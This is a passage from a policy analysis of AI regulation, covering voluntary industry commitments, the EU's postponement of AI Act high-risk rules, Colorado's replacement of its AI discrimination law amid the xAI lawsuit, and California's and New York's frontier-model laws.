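Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that a promise can change a company's behavior even if no regulator can enforce it. Executives care about their reputations and sometimes hold back when no law requires it. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. But concern for reputation deters a breach only if outsiders can see it. Google's late report led to a public letter because anyone could check the date. A company that neglects the security of its model weights may face no consequences until someone steals them.

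A public promise can also make a company liable under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety controls. This discourages companies from lying about their safeguards, but it also encourages their lawyers to keep promises vague, because wording such as "aim to hold a meeting" is hard to present as a deception.

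Contracts are more reliable than voluntary commitments because the buyer can enforce them. A bank that buys an AI system can demand the outside audit that the developer promised in the accord, and refuse to pay without it. The government is a much larger customer. In May 2026, the Department of War made agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The department could have used those agreements to require stronger safeguards than the accord contains.

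The government has also used its buying power to press a company to weaken its safeguards. The National (2026) reported that Anthropic refused to remove protections from its technology despite pressure from the administration. The company had ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. Procurement therefore strengthens a voluntary promise only when the buyer wants the company to keep it.

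Some voluntary commitments later became law. In September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Seven weeks later Biden signed his executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report the red-team tests that some of them had so far only promised to run. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, but no company withdrew its commitments. The Seoul frameworks led to a more durable requirement. Several companies had already published theirs by 2025, when California made publication a legal duty for large developers.

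Voluntary commitments can also give governments a reason not to legislate. Trump ruled out federal support for "guardrails" on AI on the day of the accord, and Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies have less reason to keep a commitment when the government has said it will not replace it with a rule.

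The accord may be more useful to the Congress that sits from January 2027. Its four layers of control resemble the safety frameworks and outside audits in the FRONTIER Act. By January 2027 the six companies should have hired auditors and set up internal safety teams, so they would find it hard to tell a committee that either step is impractical.

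## How the EU postponed parts of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act got past the stages where the British and American plans stalled. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. No president or minister can revoke it alone. But the same two institutions postponed its most detailed duties in July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to apply.

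### The original timetable

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets demanding requirements for two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Separate chapters cover general-purpose AI models and transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

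Lawmakers spread the dates of application over three years:

- 2 February 2025: the bans, and a duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models. Member states also had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.
- 2 August 2026: nearly everything else, including the high-risk rules for listed uses, the transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models.
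- 2 August 2027: the high-risk rules for regulated products.

The high-risk rules came late in this sequence because they require the most preparation. A company that doesn't run a social scoring scheme has nothing to do when the practice becomes illegal, but one that sells software for ranking job applicants has to set up a risk management process, check its training data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and document all of it before the sale.

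### Why the high-risk rules needed technical standards

The Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. Technical standards were meant to supply the detail. If the recruitment company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirement that the standard covers. Without a standard, the company must decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend its decision if a regulator disagrees.

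In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which work largely by consensus. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still under development.

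The standards bodies had a hard job because their committees are used to things that engineers can measure, such as the load a cable will bear, and the Act also called for standards on risks to fundamental rights. They started more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, so they worked from a draft that politicians were still changing. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the last formal vote on the most delayed standards, which saved some months but not enough.

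Outsiders have found this work hard to follow, much of which takes place in committees to which large companies can afford to send experts. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission for more openness, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

### The other late parties

Standards are voluntary, so their absence did not legally prevent the Act from applying, as Caroli stressed in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* soon after the Commission proposed the delay. She argued that companies can show compliance in other ways, but that nobody can enforce the Act in a country that has not set up its authorities. Many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs, and she therefore considered their delays an even bigger factor than the missing standards.

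The problem was worse for regulated products. An outside assessor must check some of these before sale, and a national authority must first approve the assessor. A manufacturer that understood the Act could still be unable to comply if no suitable assessor had been approved yet.

The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were due by February 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, records that they were still in draft when the postponement became law in July. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards bodies fail to deliver, but it had not produced those either. AI companies and standards committees took most of the public blame for the delay, though the Commission, which proposed it, had caused some of it.

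### A trigger or a fixed date

On 19 November 2025, after officials had denied for months that any delay was coming, the Commission published two packages of amendments to EU digital laws. The package for the AI Act became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Brussels, an omnibus is a single bill that changes several laws at once.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough standards and guidance were available. The rules would apply to listed uses six months after that decision and to regulated products twelve months after it. If the Commission made the decision late or never made it, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay for listed uses could therefore be at most 16 months,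 as *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, pointed out.

Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and kept the two final dates. Under the law they adopted, the high-risk rules apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready.

The trigger made sense because the stated reason for the delay was that companies lacked the tools to comply. If the standards had arrived early, the protection would have started early too. For example, if the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, the recruitment company would have had to comply from August 2027, four months sooner than it now does. The backstop dates also followed the advice in New Zealand's drafting guidelines.

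A trigger would have left companies planning for an unknown date, with as little as six months' notice. It would also have given the Commission control over when a contentious law began, so lobbyists would have had a new target and officials could have put off the decision until the backstop without consequences for themselves. Because the standards were coming so slowly, the trigger would probably have brought the rules forward by a few months at best, so the legislators gave up little by choosing a fixed date that companies can budget for.

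Because the date is fixed, the duties will apply in late 2027 even if the standards are still missing, unless Parliament and the Council vote for another postponement. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law, the legislators wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that the support is ready in good time. Recitals create no duty, so the Commission faces no penalty if it is late again.

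### From proposal to Official Journal in eight months

The EU took more than three years to go from proposing the AI Act to publishing it, but amended it in eight months because the August 2026 deadline gave both sides a reason to settle. Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of companies from 2 August, with no standards in place and, in some countries, no authority to enforce the rules.

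Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some wanted AI in those products to come under existing product safety law instead of the AI Act. The two sides reached a political agreement on 7 May, which the European Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

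A political agreement is still only a promise to vote. Accounts differ on when the votes took place, and the Parliament's own research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The Official Journal, which settles the matter, has a different sequence in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position | 16 June |
| Council approves it | 29 June |
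| Presidents of both institutions sign | 8 July |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 24 July |
| Entry into force | 27 July |

The regulation was not enacted until it was signed on 8 July. It entered into force three days after publication instead of the usual 20 days, which would have ended in mid-August, after the duties it was meant to postpone had already begun to apply.

In the final vote, 423 members of the European Parliament voted for the bill, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. The abstentions suggest that many members disliked the bill but did not want to be responsible for what would happen on 2 August without it.

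### What changed and what didn't

The postponement covered less of the Act than its critics or its supporters sometimes implied:

| Duty | Original date | Date now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Same | On time |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Same | On time |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same | On time |
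| Hidden, machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026 | Same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | Postponed for older systems |
| High-risk rules, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk rules, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |
| High-risk rules, machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through delegated rules | Postponed and moved to another law |
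| National test environments ("sandboxes") for new AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Staff understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | In application | Softened |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Added |

The EU did not postpone the duties that matter most for frontier models. Developers of general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, the same deadline as in the original Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

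Developers of general-purpose AI models have had to comply without harmonised standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but signing it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. This weakens the argument that duties cannot apply until standards exist. But a few dozen well-funded companies build these models and can negotiate a code with the Commission directly, while the high-risk rules cover a far larger and more mixed group, including small software companies that have never dealt with a product regulator.

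One company can face several timetables under the Act. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks in the EU welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, which affect their credit scoring. From August, they still had to tell customers when a chatbot was answering them.

#### The duties that became weaker

The staff training rule became easier to satisfy. Companies previously had to try to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Offering a short course is probably enough to comply.

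Machinery makers won a larger concession. Their products moved to a part of the Act where most of its provisions do not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation by August 2028. An industrial robot with an AI safety system was due to come under rules already enacted, but will now come under delegated rules that the Commission has yet to write. The Act still applies directly to lifts, toys and medical devices, but the Commission can waive particular duties for their makers where product safety law already gives equal protection.

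A third change affects companies that judge their system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area. The Act requires them to register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it and removed two of the details companies must provide, including the short summary of why they think the system is not high-risk. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners looking for doubtful exemptions will have less public information.

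#### Products that escape for good

The high-risk rules exempt systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The main exception is for systems that public authorities will use, which must comply by August 2030. Moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore extends this exemption to systems released in those 16 months, possibly for as long as companies sell them.

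Under the amended text, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling other units of the same type and model afterwards. The recruitment company could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep offering the same software for years without a conformity assessment. Software vendors update their products often, and a significant update would bring the system under the rules. But "significant" is open to argument, and a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to keep each change small.

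#### The duties that legislators added

The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on nudifier apps. In January 2026, the Grok scandal that led India's ministry to threaten X also reached European politicians. Parliament and the Council then added the ban to the list of prohibited practices.

The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. A company may not sell a system designed to make such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such material. The ban does not cover cartoons.

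The AI Act's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office would share enforcement (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

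The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, so it was not written purely to please the large AI companies. The Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot from the model's developer. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company co-operate.

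### Repair, retreat or more time

According to the recitals, the EU postponed the high-risk rules because late standards and late national authorities threatened to make them ineffective and more expensive than was justified. This explains the postponement well but the other changes poorly. A missing standard is no reason to shorten the entries in a public database or to weaken a training duty that had already applied for more than a year.

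Critics see the postponement as a retreat. *The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, argues that the Commission should have spent its effort on guidance, standards and enforcement instead of reopening a law that had taken years to negotiate. It says the process became "a vehicle for deregulation". Bieker and Nolan, writing on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026), attributed the proposals to a fear of missing out on AI. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, saw them as part of a broader shift, after a decade in which the EU had expected comprehensive digital rules to encourage growth.

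The EU was under pressure from companies and governments. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that regulation was holding back industrial AI. The Trump administration attacked EU digital rules throughout 2025 and threatened tariffs over them.

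The changes fit European industry's wishes better than American ones. The leading American AI companies were most exposed to the duties on general-purpose AI models, which took effect on schedule. The machinery exemption, which addresses a complaint from German manufacturers, is the clearest case of a concession that had little to do with missing standards. American pressure may still have influenced officials in Brussels, but its effect is harder to find in the text of the changes.

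Supporters of the Omnibus said it would make Europe more competitive. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* doubts that regulation is the main obstacle. It cites figures showing that American start-ups attract investment worth about 0.74% of GDP, against 0.35% in Britain and Ireland, the best-performing European region. Since Britain is outside the EU and has no AI Act, the comparison suggests that something other than the Act is holding investment back. But the Act may still be expensive to comply with, and a small company can suffer from both that expense and a lack of investment.

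Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Omnibus for a different reason. She thinks that the Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus left this design in place. She describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that helps citizens influence policy, also argues that a delay is no solution if the rules are too complicated to work.

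AlgorithmWatch wants stronger protection and Raposo wants lighter duties, but both can fairly complain about the delay. It left people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and companies will face nearly the same requirements when it ends. An article for Jean Monnet Saar, a European law site at Saarland University, attributes this result to the Commission's method. The Commission collected specific complaints in workshops and turned them into technical amendments, which even specialists find hard to read, without deciding what the Act as a whole should look like.

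Raposo is right that the Omnibus did not rethink the high-risk rules, though "cosmetic" understates the machinery change, the new ban and the AI Office's powers. Another postponement is possible because companies that found those rules too heavy in 2025 will probably still find them too heavy in 2027, and they now know that lobbying for time can work. The Commission will soon have a chance to reopen the subject. It plans to finish a "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

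### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The high-risk rules remained law after the postponement, with set dates for when they would apply. The Commission's proposed law on AI liability had no such protection because it had not been enacted.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act, which sets out what companies must do before harm occurs. The directive would have helped people sue after an AI system harmed them. Claimants often can't prove what went wrong inside a system, so the directive would have let courts order the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the claimant showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

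Negotiations on the AI Liability Directive made little progress while the EU institutions concentrated on the AI Act. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in an annex to its annual work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement. The same day, at a summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation of AI. The Commission denied that American pressure was the reason, and the work programme must have been in preparation for some time before the speech. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the directive through Parliament, objected that only big technology companies would benefit. There was no vote in which he could stop the withdrawal, and the Commission completed it that October.

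The Commission needed majorities in Parliament and the Council to delay the enacted Act, and it had to accept a new ban it had not asked for. It needed only to give reasons to withdraw the proposed directive. Parliament and the Council can protest a withdrawal, but they cannot adopt a withdrawn proposal.

Another law does some of what the directive would have done. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets courts order disclosure and presume some facts in the claimant's favour. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a biased ranking system would have to rely on national and EU discrimination law. The AI Act's high-risk rules could strengthen such a claim by requiring the employer and the software company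 to keep records, but those rules won't apply until December 2027.

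## US state laws that were vetoed, narrowed or replaced

Colorado passed the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. The EU delayed its rules but kept most of the duties. Colorado's legislature delayed its law too, then replaced it with a lighter one before anyone had enforced it. The governors of California and New York obtained weaker rules for frontier models than their legislatures had first passed.

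### A law its own backers promised to change

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 required developers of certain AI systems, and the businesses that use them (deployers), to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. For example, a tenant-screening program might reject applicants of one race more often than equally reliable applicants of another.

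The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records that senators introduced the bill on 10 April 2024 and passed it 23–11 on 3 May. The House passed it 41–22 on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The page gives 17 May as the effective date, but the bill's duties were to apply only from 1 February 2026.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" and urged the industry to use the time before the law applied to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Almost immediately, he signed a second letter with Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator behind the bill, and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would enforce it. In it, they promised to revisit the law because of the technology industry's concerns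 (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Companies that paid to comply early therefore risked wasting money on requirements that might change.

Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. Legislators then passed a short bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which replaced "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026". Its title describes measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but the bill only postponed them. It took three days from introduction to signature, according to Plural's bill-tracking page *SB 25B-004* (2025).

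Polis next convened a working group of business, education and consumer representatives. On 17 March 2026 he announced that the group had unanimously agreed to drop the audit requirements and concentrate on notices to the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). Polis was hardly neutral, since he had publicly supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, as reported in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC.

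### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, three weeks after the working group's announcement. The timing matters because the lawsuit is sometimes an easy explanation for what followed. The plan to replace the law already existed, and so did most of its content. The suit and the federal pressure behind it probably made legislators more anxious to finish, but they did not start the rewrite.

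According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce. It argued that the law would force developers to adopt Colorado's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

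The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, after President Trump ordered it to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection in two ways, by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting discrimination in favour of diversity. No court has ruled on the first argument, but if one did accept it, states would struggle to require any company to test an AI system for unequal results, because fixing them usually involves paying attention to race or sex.

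On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a suspension that both sides had requested. Under it, Attorney General Weiser may not even investigate violations of the 2024 law, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to make that request, starting from the day he adopts final rules under the law.

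The order therefore also affects the new law. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI could wait until 28 January to file. If the judge then ruled on 1 June, Colorado could not pursue any violation committed on or before 15 June 2027. As worded, the order protects every company, not just xAI. It could end sooner if xAI drops the case, which it may do because the duties it attacked most strongly are disappearing.

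### Thirteen days to replace it

The legislature passed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, with very little opposition. Senators introduced it on 1 May and passed it 34–1 on 7 May, and the House passed it 57–6 two days later. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

Sources differ on when the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) was signed and when it takes effect. It was signed on 14 May, but *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, gives the date as 20 May. The legislature's page also lists 14 May as the effective date, but that applies only to the clauses on rule-making and a few others. Under section 5 of the signed text, the rest takes effect on 1 January 2027.

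That includes the repeal of the old duties. On a literal reading, the 2024 law's requirements began to apply on 30 June 2026 and will end on 1 January 2027. They have had no practical force, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the court order prevents him from doing so. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser had also confirmed he would not enforce the original law over the summer.

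### What Colorado gave up and what it kept

The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | High-risk AI that makes a decision or is a substantial factor in it, in eight areas | Automated technology that "materially influences" a decision, in seven areas |
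| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessment | Required, with a risk management programme and a yearly review | None; companies keep records for three years |
| Telling the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the consumer | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | The main reasons for it | A plain account of the system's role, within 30 days |
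| Human review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Review by a trained person who can overrule the decision, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem until 2030 |

Legislators removed one area, legal services, which National Law Review lists under the old law. They also exempted or accommodated several industries. Health-care organisations are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions, and insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business.

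The new act is wider in that it covers any computation on personal data that has enough influence on a decision, so a scoring formula without machine learning could qualify. It also has no exemption for small companies or non-profits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observed in *A view from DC*.

The 2026 text also makes human review harder to fake. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The 2024 law did not include these requirements. The weak point is the condition that review be "commercially reasonable", which gives a business that handles thousands of applications an argument for refusing it altogether.

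Discrimination remains illegal under older state law. The new act divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. It also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to another, so a software vendor can no longer require its customers to cover that cost. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this provision.

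Developers of general-purpose AI models can avoid most of the act. It does not count a chatbot as decision-making technology if nobody markets it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A separate law from the same session, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators from 1 January 2027 to tell users that they are talking to AI, estimate users' ages and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. The disclosure duty was in the 2024 law, so the Chatbot Safety Act restores part of what the legislature cut.

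### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision and how consumers can use their rights. It gives his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will take 40% of one employee's time.

Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August, asked for comments by 4 September and promised a revised version by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revision is dated 6 October, and the public hearing followed on 26 October. Even on the original schedule, companies would have had at most a few weeks between seeing the final text and having to comply.

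Business groups asked for more time at the hearing. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, made the fullest case. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked that duties under the rules start no earlier than twelve months after publication, or at least in stages. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber replied that this does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

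Term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, days after the act takes effect, and his successor will not have made the same promise. A twelve-month delay in the rules would not postpone the statute, which sets its own start date. Companies would still have to give notices and explanations from January, with less guidance on what to put in them.

The two sides also disagree about what "materially influences" means. Under the revised draft, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matches it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. That is true, but the company holds nearly all the evidence about how the reviewer worked, and it can rebut the presumption by showing that the review was independent. Without the presumption, a company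 could defeat most complaints by saying that a person looked at the file.

A lawyer for the consumer group EPIC told the hearing that many of Colorado's draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The law firm Seyfarth, however, concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the August draft created more work for companies than the statutes suggested. An agency can restore some of the detail that legislators removed, but not a duty of care that the statute no longer contains.

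California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. The state's privacy agency made them under an existing privacy statute, and they are already final. Zweifel-Keegan points out that they cover only systems that replace human judgement almost entirely, and only businesses above certain sizes. Where they apply, they are stricter than Colorado's because a company must generally let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can reverse the result.

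### California's veto and the law that followed

California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt to regulate frontier models, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, after both houses passed it in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach led to harm.

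Wiener argued that the bill mostly required companies to do safety testing they had already promised. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. Other critics feared that companies would stop publishing model weights if they could be held liable for what other people did with a model. Anthropic secured amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

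Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable in principle but doesn't explain his later choices well. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, audits and exposure to large lawsuits.

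An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended focusing on transparency, and Wiener wrote SB 53 largely along those lines. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it before the vote.

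### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form close to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it. New York governors can approve a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session, so the text she signed is not the one that will apply. The legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

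| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
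| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

The amendments made New York's law similar to California's, as developers wanted, since two similar laws are cheaper to comply with than two different ones. They removed the only clause that could have stopped a model's release, but kept New York's faster deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office, which California lacks, within the state's financial regulator.

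Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes Colorado as joining other states that had already scaled back AI legislation. Virginia's legislature passed a law resembling Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Texas began with a similar plan, but the version it enacted that June mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building a system with the intention to discriminate. The Federal Trade Commission responded to Colorado's narrower law by proposing a policy statement under which the changes still fell short, as the advisory's title indicates.

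### When narrowing is a loss

Whether a state lost anything by weakening a law depends on what would have happened to the stronger version. Colorado's 2024 law was stronger on paper than its replacement, but its duties had already been delayed once, its enforcer had agreed not to enforce them, and they faced a federal lawsuit. If legislators had refused to compromise, the likely result in 2026 would have been another delay or a long court fight. Compared with that, the replacement's modest right to an explanation and a human review looks like a gain, provided it takes effect.

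However, the new act drops the impact assessments and yearly reviews that could have revealed disparities between groups. Suppose a screening program rejects 30% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally reliable applicants from another. Under the new act, each rejected person may receive an accurate explanation and correct an error in their data. But no single applicant can see the difference between the two rates, and the act no longer requires anyone to calculate it. A discrimination suit could still expose an unlawful pattern, but somebody would first need a reason to suspect it.

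Business groups see less of a loss, because they doubt that the paperwork would have prevented much discrimination. The duties also had not been tried before, and a small employer would have had to assess software that only the vendor understood. These are fair criticisms of how the law divided the work, but weaker reasons to require no testing at all, since the vendor could have tested the software once for all its customers.

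The case for accepting a weaker law is stronger in California. The veto of SB 1047 delayed even the mild publishing and reporting duties by a year, but SB 53 then applied on time. It made promises binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. A company whose framework rules out releasing a model with certain abilities must loosen the framework before releasing one, and must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, a problem that SB 1047's outright ban would not have had.

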